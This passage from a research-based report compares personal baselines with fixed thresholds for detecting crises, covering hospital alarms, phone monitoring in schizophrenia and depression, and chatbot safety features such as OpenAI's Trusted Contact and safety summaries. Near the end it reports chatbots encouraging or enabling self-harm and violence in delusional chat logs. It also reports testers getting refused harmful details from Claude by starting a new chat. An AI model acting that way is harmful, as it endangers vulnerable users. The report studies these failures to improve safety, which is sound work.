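2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays off until they do.
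3. If an automated system detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes no part of the conversation.

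The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. None of these steps requires a comparison with the user's past, so the feature could work without a baseline.

Warning the user before any human review protects the user's control. OpenAI states that if the user gets no warning, the conversation will not go to reviewers and the contact will not hear about it. A user who was quoting a play can tell the contact so before a message arrives. But the warning could also lead someone in real danger to stop writing.

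Strangers at OpenAI may still read the conversation, and the message tells the contact something very private even without a transcript. If the flag was a mistake, nobody can take the message back. OpenAI also receives the contact's name and address before that person has agreed to anything. OpenAI's classifiers check conversations for safety concerns whether or not the user enrols, so enrolling mainly affects who learns of a flag.

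Meta gives teenagers less control. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announces alerts to parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account when the teenager's conversations with Meta's chatbot suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews every flagged chat, and in ambiguous cases Meta alerts the parent. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers who seem to be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year.

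### People who never opt in

An opt-in system helps only those who have signed up. If 10% of users in crisis had named a trusted contact and the detector caught 90% of those users' crises, contacts could hear about at most 9% of all the crises. Ben would have little reason to name a contact before his first crisis. Someone with nobody to name can't use the feature, and isolated people may be among those who most need it.

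But some people at high risk would probably enrol. An expert quoted in *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU. Here's why* expects that people who know their vulnerabilities might accept monitoring for times when they are suffering. Ana, who has sent bleak messages for two years, may be one of them. A company could also ask every new user whether they want to name a contact, which would reach more people than a page in the settings menu.

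Opting out is a harder problem, because a user who is becoming manic or suicidal can remove their trusted contact just when it matters most. Delaying the removal by a few days would prevent that, but it would endanger someone whose contact had become abusive. Letting users choose the delay in advance might be a reasonable compromise, since they know the relationship and would be deciding while well.

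### Keeping less

Defenders of baselines reply that a system can learn what is usual for a user without keeping a full history of their states. Four designs reduce the stored record in different ways.

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline stored on the user's own device | The company has no central collection of histories to leak, reuse or hand over | Anyone who can unlock the device may find the history, and any flag sent to the company is still revealing |
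| Deletion after a few weeks | Old crises disappear | Recent crises remain, and a court may order the company to stop deleting |
| Running averages without messages | The user's words, and anything they wrote about other people | The averages show the person's usual mood |
| Short written summary | Most of the conversation | The most sensitive fact is in the form that is easiest to read and misuse |

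A phone can easily do the arithmetic for a personal baseline. But the largest language models run on company servers, so a chatbot's users would still send their messages there. Keeping the baseline on the phone protects only the history, so the company would have to promise separately to delete the messages. It also makes errors harder to study, because researchers can't pool histories that never leave people's phones. If a user loses the phone and has no backup, the system has to build the baseline again from nothing.

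Short retention affects some users more than others. If a system deletes scores after 30 days, someone who writes every day always has about 30 readings, and their personal range extends about 2.1 standard deviations either side of their average. Someone who writes once a week has about four readings and a range of about 3.6 standard deviations either side, so the system would miss many more real changes in that person. If a user's crisis began two months ago, the system will also have deleted their scores from before it.

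A running average needs very little storage. The exponentially weighted average *E* described earlier requires only yesterday's value and today's score, and the variance *V* can work the same way:

*V*<sub>today</sub> = (1 − λ) × (*V*<sub>yesterday</sub> + λ × (*x*<sub>today</sub> − *E*<sub>yesterday</sub>)²)

After updating the baseline, the system can delete today's score *x*, because the stored average and measure of spread are enough to calculate an approximate z-score for the next day. With λ = 0.2 and one update a day, scores older than 30 days together contribute only about 0.1% of the average, so old data gradually fades from the baseline without a deletion date.

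But anyone who has two successive averages can recover the deleted score. If a user's average bleakness score rises from 50 to 56 overnight, the day's score must have been (56 − 0.8 × 50) / 0.2 = 80. A company that makes daily backups would therefore keep a full history of the user's scores without meaning to, unless it deleted the old copies.

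## What hospital alarms and phone monitoring of patients have shown

Whether using a personal history justifies the loss of privacy depends partly on how much it improves the flags. Medicine is a useful source of evidence because hospitals can check an alarm against what later happened to the patient. Psychiatric researchers have also spent about ten years comparing the phone data of people with schizophrenia against each person's own past data.

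### A fever alarm set for each patient

One of the best results for individual baselines comes from CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses a patient's own modified immune cells. The treatment can cause cytokine release syndrome, an inflammatory reaction that often starts with a fever. *Hospital Is Not the Home* (Wilkes, Kramer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 28 CAR-T patients in hospital who wore a monitoring device while nurses cared for them as usual. An alarm set at the patient's baseline temperature plus two standard deviations detected signs of the syndrome a median of 184 minutes before the nurses did. With a fixed limit, the lead was only 22 minutes, and in about a quarter of cases the alarm was at least 43 minutes slower than the nurses.

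The fixed limit was not significantly more specific, so the earlier warning doesn't seem to have come with many extra false alarms. But 28 patients are too few to be sure, and Wilkes and colleagues work for Best Buy Health, a company that sells remote monitoring.

Temperature is also an unusually good case for a personal baseline. In adults with fever, skin or armpit sensors can read almost 1.5°C above or below core temperature. If a sensor always reads low on one patient, that patient's baseline will be low too, and subtracting the baseline removes the error. A fixed limit of 38°C doesn't correct for it. Doctors also know when CAR-T treatment begins, so they can measure a baseline before the dangerous period, and they know which complication to look for.

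### Personal limits after surgery

Personal limits did less well when the complications were more varied. In Amsterdam, van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues replayed recordings from 39 surgical patients through several alarm rules (*Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, 2021). A patch had measured each patient's heart rate, breathing and armpit temperature every two minutes. The patients had 18 complications during monitoring, including pneumonia, wound infections and a blood clot in the lung.

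The original system sounded an alarm if readings stayed outside fixed limits for about 14 minutes. The personal version used the same limits for the first 24 hours, then replaced them with the 1st and 99th percentiles of the patient's own readings from those 24 hours. In the table, an alarm counts as an early warning if it sounded in the 24 hours before diagnosis and the complication could plausibly have caused it.

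| Alarm rule | Complications with an early warning | Alarms per patient per day | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fixed limits | 7 of 18 (39%) | 0.49 | 59% |
| Personal limits | 10 of 18 (56%) | 1.81 | 83% |
| Steep rise or fall over four hours | 9 of 18 (50%) | 3.47 | 94% |
| Limits adjusted for recovery and daytime, with a longer delay | 11 of 18 (61%) | 0.59 | 70% |

Personal limits gave early warning of three more complications than the fixed limits, but they set off about 220 extra alarms over the whole study, or more than 70 for each extra complication. The rule in the last row used no personal history and gave early warning of four more complications with about 17 extra alarms. It raised the upper limits for the first four days after surgery, raised those for heart rate and breathing further during the day, and waited longer before sounding. When the researchers added personal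 limits to a similar combination, alarms rose to 2.33 per patient per day with no gain in early warnings.

The success of that rule is hard to explain, though. Each of its three changes makes an alarm harder to trigger, and each one alone reduced both the number of alarms and the number of complications caught. A higher limit can split one long abnormal spell into several shorter ones, each with its own alarm, which might explain part of the increase. The researchers also chose the best settings and combination using the same 39 patients, so the rule would probably do worse on new ones.

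The choice of baseline may explain why personal limits raised so many false alarms. Heart rate, breathing and temperature are typically higher in the first days after an operation. As these readings settle during recovery, they may fall below a patient's personal lower limit. Getting out of bed may push them above an upper limit based on a day of lying still. Van Rossum and colleagues question whether a patient's earlier readings after surgery should alone define what is normal.

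### Reducing alarms without a history

Hospitals can also remove many false alarms by filtering the data. Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff (2024), in *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, review a study that applied the limits of NEWS, the forerunner of NEWS2, to continuous recordings from 716 patients. The limits produced a median of 137 alarms per patient per day. Removing faulty readings reduced this to 101, and also requiring abnormal readings to last for a set time reduced it to 19.

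The length of the time window also made a large difference to the number of alarms among CAR-T patients whom Wilkes and colleagues' company monitored at home. In one programme, an alarm sounded when the median of a vital sign over 30 or 60 minutes crossed a limit, and thirty patients triggered 670 alarms in four months. In a comparable programme that used 15-minute medians, six patients triggered 436 alarms in one month, with no notable difference in outcomes. However, alarms based on a longer window respond more slowly and may miss a short but serious episode.

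Wilkes and colleagues still recommend personal limits at home, where patients live more normally than on a ward. But their data show how wide those limits may need to be. In the 159,645 home blood pressure readings they collected from 5,418 patients, about 20% of systolic readings on a typical day differed by more than 20 mmHg from the same patient's reading the day before. A rule that flagged every change of that size would probably raise mostly false alarms, from harmless causes such as a badly fitted cuff or a walk up the stairs.

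### Why the number of alarms is a poor measure

Some studies of individual limits report only the number of alarms. *Triage specific patient monitoring greatly impacts the number of alarming events* (Bech, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) compared the monitor's standard limits with limits based on triage category, the urgency level staff assign on arrival. The study used 628,839 measurements from 884 patients in a Danish emergency department.

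With the triage limits, the total number of alarms rose by 35%. Alarms fell from 70 to 22 among patients who needed resuscitation and from 1,433 to 450 among very urgent patients, but rose from 1,844 to 5,661 among non-urgent patients and from 12 to 144 in the fast-track group.

Under the triage limits, readings had to be more abnormal to set off an alarm in patients already known to be very ill than in patients thought to be well. That could help staff find someone they had wrongly judged non-urgent, but it could also hide a further decline in someone very sick. Bech and colleagues did not check which alarms were useful, so their counts can't show whether either happened. Because the limits depended on a patient's category and not on earlier readings, the study tested subgroup thresholds.

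Results in intensive care are also mixed. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine recent studies of alarm management. In one, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% reduced the alarms that needed no action by up to 43%, but in another, the total number of alarms rose after staff set individual limits. The studies rarely measured patient outcomes.

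Fewer false alarms can still matter. Estimates of the share of intensive care alarms that need no action range from 72% to 99%, and nurses who hear alarms all day may respond slowly or silence them. But the number of false alarms is useful only alongside the number of real emergencies that the rule detected.

### Rising scores and high scores

A trend is the simplest personal comparison because it needs only a few recent readings from the same patient. Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, followed 11,331 patients on general wards in three Finnish hospitals. They compared early warning scores from the first three days with deaths later in the month.

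| Patients | Median score, first day | Median score, third day |
|---|---|---|
| Died on days 4–7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Did not die on days 4–7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Scores rose among the patients who died and fell among the others, which supports watching for change. But most of the difference between the groups was present on the first day, when they were already 3.5 points apart. The gap grew by only 1.5 points over the next two days. The third day's score also includes any change since the first, and Loisa and colleagues did not test whether knowing the trend improves on knowing the latest score. Some patients survived with rising scores and others died with falling ones, and the researchers say their averages can't provide a rule for use at the bedside.

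Other personal information can improve a common score without any history of the patient's readings. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* describes a recalibrated version of NEWS that includes age and sex. Its developers built the score using data on 95,553 emergency patients in the Netherlands and tested it on 14,809 in Denmark. The new score predicted death in hospital better than NEWS did.

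Unusual vital signs are also easier to predict than actual harm. Aagaard and colleagues describe a model that learned what stable patients look like from the last 24 hours before an uneventful discharge. They tested whether it could tell those hours from the eight hours before a patient got worse. The model scored 0.77 to 0.99 when getting worse was defined as a high NEWS total, but only 0.59 to 0.61 when it was defined as a serious adverse event, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. NEWS is calculated from the same vital signs the model used, so predicting a high total was largely a matter of recognising abnormal readings, whereas predicting an adverse event required inferring from those readings that harm was about to happen.

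### Phone data before a relapse

Individual baselines seem well suited to detecting relapse in schizophrenia, because interviews with patients suggest that the early signs differ greatly between people but are often consistent within one person. A phone can record where someone goes, how much they use the screen, roughly when they sleep and how often they call or text. Researchers call the use of such data *digital phenotyping*. Three studies that looked for departures from a person's usual pattern reported very different levels of accuracy.

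Henson, D’Mello and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*, studied 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 healthy volunteers. Their detector flagged days when two kinds of data, such as movement and sleep, were both unusual. It had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%.

*Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) used recordings from 60 patients, 18 of whom relapsed. The paper's detector was a neural network that worked much like the Fitbit detector described in the first section. The neural network's median sensitivity was 25% and its median specificity was 88%.

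In *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* (2023), Cohen, Naslund and colleagues followed 76 people with schizophrenia and 56 healthy volunteers in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. Unusual readings were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times. But only 13 of the 188 unusual readings were close to a relapse, and the sensitivity was 0.6%.

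### How the unit of counting changes the result

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Henson and colleagues counted people, so someone who relapsed counted as one success if the detector flagged them. Adler and colleagues counted days, so a perfect score would have required a flag on every one of the 30 days before a relapse. Cohen and colleagues' totals come to three results for each day of participation, probably one for each of the three kinds of data they analysed.

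| Study | Unit | Flagged before or with a relapse | Flagged otherwise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henson and colleagues | Person | 89% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Adler and colleagues | Day | 25% | 12% | 2.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues | One kind of data on one day | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.1 |

The ratio in the last column is a fairer measure of how informative a flag is. In both the second and third studies, flags were about twice as common before a relapse as at other times, even though the studies' sensitivities differed about fortyfold.

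Counting the same flags by month instead of by day would raise both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate of Adler and colleagues' detector. If each of the 30 days before a relapse had an independent 25% chance of a flag, at least one flag would almost certainly appear, so the sensitivity would be close to 100%. But if each healthy day had an independent 12% chance of a flag, about 98% of ordinary months would contain one too. Real flags come in runs, so both figures would be lower in practice, but a sensitivity still means little without the unit of time and the false-alarm rate for that unit.

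The number of flags over a year may be more useful to a patient or doctor. Based on Adler and colleagues' median figures, someone who relapsed once in a year would get seven or eight flags in the month before the relapse and about 40 in the other eleven months. At that rate, a text message asking how the person is doing might be a reasonable response to each flag, but an urgent appointment would not be.

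Cohen and colleagues' detector raised far fewer flags, but each flag was not much more reliable. About 3.4% of their results fell in the month before a relapse, so random flags would have been right about 3.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the detector's flags. The participants had 23 relapses, so the detector missed at least ten, even if each of its 13 correct flags came before a different relapse.

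These percentages would be lower in ordinary care. Cohen and colleagues put the relapse rate at up to 20% of patients a year. At that rate, a patient has about a 1.6% chance on any given day of being in the month before a relapse, and a flag would raise that chance to about 3.4%.

### Why live use would be harder

Henson and colleagues' result is the most encouraging of the three, but most of the relapses were mild by the usual clinical measures. No participant went into hospital, and 23 of the relapses were cases in which a clinician had noted worse symptoms or increased care. The researchers also calculated the baselines after collecting the data, so the baselines could draw on later readings that a live system would not yet have. People took part for between 3 and 12 months, so some had many more chances to be flagged than others.

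Over a quarter of the people flagged were healthy volunteers. Many of the volunteers were undergraduates, and Henson and colleagues suggest that students' irregular schedules could explain the flags. An exam week can look like a large change from a student's baseline without being a sign of illness.

Adler and colleagues' detector had a different advantage that a live system would lack. They set a separate threshold for each person who had relapsed, using some of the days before that person's relapses to find the best value, and tested it on days they had held back. This is a fair way to study whether people have a consistent pattern, but a live system could set a threshold this way only for someone who had already relapsed while it was monitoring them.

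Four of their participants relapsed more than once, so the researchers could look for a personal pattern. One woman's phone detected more conversations before all three of her relapses, but the clinical notes from the second record that she had mostly stopped speaking. Another participant's phone data suggested that he slept longer before each relapse, while his notes record trouble sleeping. The phone estimated sleep partly from movement and screen use, so a man lying awake without touching it could appear to be asleep. Both changes from baseline may have been real, but a doctor who took the phone data literally would have misunderstood what had changed.

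Missing data also makes detection harder. Cohen and colleagues received only 28.5% of the survey answers and 57.4% of the sensor data they expected. Some people may have ignored the reminders, switched off location tracking or let the battery run low. People who are becoming ill may do these things more often, so a gap in the data can itself be a warning sign. In Adler and colleagues' study, however, the unusual days had fewer missing hours than other days.

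Cohen and colleagues also looked for lasting shifts in behaviour, which are more common than relapses. They found that these shifts tended to occur within ten days of changes in questionnaire scores for psychosis, depression, anxiety and sleep. The control charts described earlier are meant to detect this kind of change, but they have to do so as each day's data arrives, while Cohen and colleagues searched completed records. They also tested many combinations of sensors and questionnaires, some of which would match by chance, and they call for a study designed to test the idea.

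### How much of mood prediction is knowing the person's usual level

None of those results isolates the value of personal history. Adler and colleagues come closest, because they varied how much of the relapsing patients' own data from healthy periods they used for training. Their best model used 80% of that data, the largest share they tried. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison for depression in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*.

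Researchers studied 183 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had mild to severe symptoms of depression and were receiving online support or clinical care. The students took a short adaptive questionnaire that scored their depression from 0 to 100, while an app recorded their movement, phone use, sleep and contacts for up to 40 weeks. The researchers trained three kinds of model on the first 70% of each person's record and used them to predict the rest.

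| Model | Variation in scores that it explained | People whose mood it predicted better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | Under 5% | 59% |
| The same, plus each person's usual level | 30–46% | 66% |
| A separate model for each person | 37–66% | 79% |

The ranges in the middle column reflect different ways of filling in the days between questionnaires. Most of the improvement in that column came from adding each person's usual level, a simple combined approach. The column pools everyone, so a model can do well by learning who tends to be more depressed. For example, it could correctly predict that Ana will sound gloomy again next week, but that would be no use as a warning.

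The last column is a better test of whether a model follows changes within one person, and the separate models did best there too. The same behaviour often meant different things in different people, which is the problem Molenaar warned about. For example, visiting a more varied set of places went with worse depression in some students and milder depression in others. Across the whole group, no single measure had more than a very weak correlation with depression.

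Balliu and colleagues report that the separate models explained 84% of the variation one week ahead and 73% four weeks ahead, but these figures are for a smooth curve that the researchers had drawn through each person's questionnaire scores. When they instead carried each score forward until the next one, the separate models explained 37% overall. The higher figures call for some caution because a smooth curve removes the sudden changes that a crisis detector needs to catch.

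Adding phone data reduced the average percentage error of the separate models by about two thirds, compared with models that used only the person's earlier depression scores and the day of the study. The share of variation explained rose by only about 7%. Students whose moods varied most were the hardest to predict, although phone data also improved the forecasts most for them. Each student in the analysis had completed at least five questionnaires, and typically 13, so the separate models also depended on students continuing to report how they felt.

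### Where prediction stands

The studies of schizophrenia and student depression are from before 2025, and their models are modest by current standards. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* (Smyrnis, Theleritis and colleagues, 2024), a review, found eight studies that used phones or wearables to predict psychotic relapse. The best model would score a period near a relapse higher than a healthy period about 77% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but it would still produce many false alarms.

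Newer work has reported higher figures for depression, but with a more lenient way of counting detections. The 2025 Fitbit detector had to flag only one of several overlapping weeks, so its 88% sensitivity is more comparable to Henson and colleagues' 89% than to Adler and colleagues' 25%. The similarity between 88% and 89% does not show whether prediction has improved or stayed the same.

Alam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, reviewed 47 studies published up to June 2025, most of them from high-income countries. The studies used different devices, data-cleaning methods, definitions of the same behaviours and measures of success, so the reviewers could not combine the results. Until researchers agree on some of these choices, it will be hard to tell whether a new detector scores higher because it is better or because its test was easier.

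More capable AI may find patterns in phone data that older models missed, but checking those patterns requires data from more relapses. Adler and colleagues had 20,137 days of recordings, but only 726 of those days, from 18 people, were in the month before a relapse. Larger studies with an agreed definition of relapse would probably help more than another model trained on the same few cases.

### Whether anyone is better off

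Even an accurate warning helps only if someone responds in time and has something useful to offer. It can take a long time to establish whether a warning system helps in practice. NEWS is known to predict deterioration, but *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies that compared care with and without it. Seventeen of these were simple before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the results.

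Across eleven studies, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with NEWS or NEWS2. The reviewers have low certainty in that figure, and they judged two thirds of the studies that reported relevant outcomes to be at serious or high risk of bias. No study reported that the scores did harm. This evidence for a common threshold is limited, but it covers patients' outcomes, which most research on personal limits does not.

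Some evidence supports continuous monitoring. In their review, Aagaard and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where unplanned admissions to intensive care fell from 3.4% to 2.3% of patients after the wards began using wireless monitors. Mortality and length of stay did not change. The reviewers class the alarms in that study as simple ones that can't learn from a patient's past, so the benefit can't be due to individual baselines.

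A warning system that used a machine-learning algorithm to process nurses' notes as they wrote them produced a much stronger result. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses who see a patient for hours may notice that the person has changed, and their notes could contain some of that information, even though the system did not calculate a personal baseline from vital signs.

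*Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022) reports a Danish trial of the Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS), which lets nurses adjust a patient's score based on their own assessment. Eight hospitals used either I-EWS or the standard score for six and a half months and then switched to the other. With I-EWS, nurses could lower a patient's total by up to 4 points or raise it by up to 6. They could therefore discount a low blood pressure that was normal for the patient, or add points for someone who looked much worse than expected from their measurements.

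The trial mainly tested whether 30-day mortality would be no worse with the adjusted score. The adjustments relied on nurses' judgement, which may draw on a patient's history, appearance and complaints. A baseline calculated only from the patient's past readings uses much less information, so success for I-EWS would not necessarily mean that a calculated baseline would work too.

In mental health, the closest equivalent is EMPOWER, a phone-based programme for preventing relapse in schizophrenia. Henson and colleagues say it compares early warning signs with each person's own baseline. Its developers ran a randomised trial in Scotland and Australia, which Cohen and colleagues cite as a successful use of phone surveys in a system that predicts and responds to relapse. But it was a feasibility trial, which checks whether people will join, use the phones and stay in touch. Such trials are normally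 too small to show whether a programme prevents relapses.

EMPOWER also combined phone monitoring with human support. If participants in such a programme do better than people who receive ordinary care, the reason may be the baseline, the daily questions or the person who calls when something seems wrong. To measure the effect of the baseline alone, researchers would need to give two groups the same phones and support, raise about the same number of flags in each, and vary only the rule for choosing whom to flag. If 20% of patients relapse in a year and a better rule could reduce that to 15%, a trial would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The largest of the three phone studies of relapse included 76 people with schizophrenia.

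## Whether chatbots recognise risk better when they remember the user

A chatbot can judge a message alone, alongside the rest of the conversation, or alongside earlier conversations as well. Suppose Ben asks how to find a new home for his dog. Most people who ask this are probably moving house. The question is more worrying if Ben wrote ten minutes earlier that nobody would miss him, and it is about equally worrying if he wrote that a few days earlier in a different conversation. A chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations can connect the question to the remark only in the first case.

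### Detectors that work within one conversation

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small classifier on active conversations. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, Claude's website shows a banner with ways to reach a helpline. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the system also looks for people who want to help someone else in distress, and for fiction with strong themes of suicide. Many of those users are in no danger, but a banner inconveniences them very little.

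Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a similar design for its chatbot, Gemini. A panel headed "Help is available" appears when a conversation suggests that the user may need mental health information, and a one-touch link to a crisis line appears when Gemini detects a possible crisis. CTV News reports that the link then stays visible for the rest of the conversation. It presumably disappears when the user opens a new one.

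For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers used Claude in January and February 2026 through accounts that represented teenagers. Within a conversation, Claude tended to take earlier signs of distress into account when a later question looked innocent. But testers who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts could open a new chat and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give, even with its memory feature on. The assessment doesn't report how often this happened, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

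Longer histories are also harder for a model to handle well. Anthropic tested how often three 2025 models responded appropriately to users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Taking over a conversation from an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

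The longer conversations included ambiguous cases, so length alone doesn't explain the lower scores. The last column uses real conversations, some of which an older model had handled badly. The newer model treats the older one's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. A history can therefore contain the chatbot's mistakes as well as the user's warning signs, and giving a model more of that history may make some replies worse.

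In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model handled longer conversations about as well as its predecessor but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

### Risk that builds up over weeks

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that risk often has no single tipping point. Some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They may sleep less, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot. A transcript of any one evening might contain nothing a safety filter would flag.

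Most safety tests would miss this because they grade one reply or the end of a short scripted exchange. Morrin and colleagues compare this to offering help with drinking only to people who are visibly jaundiced. They want researchers to grade whole dialogues turn by turn and record when the first warning sign appears. They also want to know what happens to the person afterwards, including how they sleep that night and, with consent, whether they later go into hospital.

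Their article makes an argument about how to test chatbots but doesn't measure whether monitoring trajectories would identify more people at risk. One case shows why it could matter that a chatbot can see the trajectory. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents knew she was anxious and depressed, but neither they nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. ChatGPT had suggested a crisis line, and nobody else had seen enough to notice the pattern.

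Morrin and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a transcript. Two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and in their clinical experience the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. Someone whose thoughts sound very disordered may be no danger to anyone. A longer transcript helps only if the person's state affects what they type, so someone who consistently hides a crisis will seem well no matter how many conversations are available.

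They also caution that frequent interruptions can feel intrusive and drive people away. An abrupt refusal may also do harm, and they compare it to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult.

### What long delusional conversations look like

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of drift that worries Morrin. They collected chat logs, many through a support group, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

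Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but participants averaged about 250 conversations each. A test with a dozen turns would be as long as many of these conversations but cover almost none of a participant's history. Some participants also carried history between conversations themselves. One had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then repeatedly pasted it into new conversations. A safety system that retains nothing between conversations is at a disadvantage when users preserve the chatbot's persona this way.

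The researchers used a language model to label each message with any of 28 codes, such as delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They gave the model only the message and the three before it. On a sample of 560 items, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Suicidal thoughts were far rarer. The model flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, and the researchers read them all and confirmed 69, a positive predictive value of 85%. For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133, or 62%. The values were this low even though the cut-off was strict and everyone in the group had come to harm. They would be much lower among ordinary users.

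Moore and colleagues had particular trouble getting the model to separate role-play from sincere statements. Three earlier messages are often too few to show that a violent line belongs to a story the user began an hour before. Looking further back might prevent some false alarms as well as catch more real crises, though the study didn't test this.

The chatbots often responded badly to sincere messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper's figure for how often they encouraged violence is 17% in one place and a third in others.

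About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The study also has no comparison group of people who chatted for just as long without coming to harm. For example, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but without such a group, researchers can't tell whether that pattern distinguishes a delusional spiral from a harmless attachment.

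### How OpenAI's safety summaries work

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on May 14, announced a way to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier remarks that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time.

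The summaries are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers. If a relevant summary exists, ChatGPT may calm the conversation down, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative. Trusted Contact, by contrast, can bring in another person. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

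OpenAI tested the update on simulated high-risk conversations in which the danger became clear only over time. The table shows how much the rate of safe responses rose.

| Where the warning signs were | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| In other conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. But because no success rate can exceed 100%, the gains limit how high the starting rates could have been. If the gains across conversations are relative, ChatGPT previously responded safely in at most 72% of the suicide and self-harm tests and 66% of the harm-to-others tests. If they are in percentage points, the limits are 61% and 48%. Either way, the earlier version failed more than a quarter of the suicide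 and self-harm tests and about a third or more of the harm-to-others tests. These were deliberately hard cases, so it would have failed much less often in everyday use.

The published results also don't show how much of the improvement came from the summaries. OpenAI introduced them together with new training that taught ChatGPT to use context more carefully. OpenAI did compare ordinary chats with and without summaries, so it could presumably run the same comparison on the hard cases.

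In those ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between the two versions. This is reassuring about the average conversation, but it doesn't show how often the summaries cause false alarms. If they made ChatGPT needlessly guarded with one user in 200, a preference test would hardly detect it, yet it would affect 4.5 million of the 900 million weekly users that NPR cites.

Errors in the summaries could cause some of those false alarms. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety, but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most summaries had trivial flaws, or that five in six were perfect and one in six was badly wrong. A summary that attributes a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist could affect ChatGPT's replies for as long as OpenAI keeps the summary.

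### Remembering a warning sign and measuring a change

A safety summary is personal history but not an individual baseline, because it records events that are alarming by a standard applied to everyone, not how the user normally writes.

The two can even have opposite effects. Suppose that Ana, whose messages are usually bleak, asks the same question about rehoming a dog. If her recent messages were alarming enough to trigger a summary, ChatGPT should treat the question more cautiously than it would if a stranger asked. A baseline of her usual messages might lead it to treat the question less cautiously.

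A summary changes the probability that the system starts from. Suppose a question is five times as common among people in crisis as among other people. For a user with no known history, the chance of a crisis might be 0.15% before the question and about 0.7% after it. For someone who described a suicide plan last week, it might be 10% before and 36% after. The question is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the higher probability could justify a very different reply.

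This approach needs an earlier warning sign, so if Ben's habits change but he never says anything alarming, there is nothing to summarise. OpenAI's results are therefore evidence that remembering explicit danger signs helps, but they don't show whether a baseline of ordinary behaviour would add anything.

### What a weekly count could add

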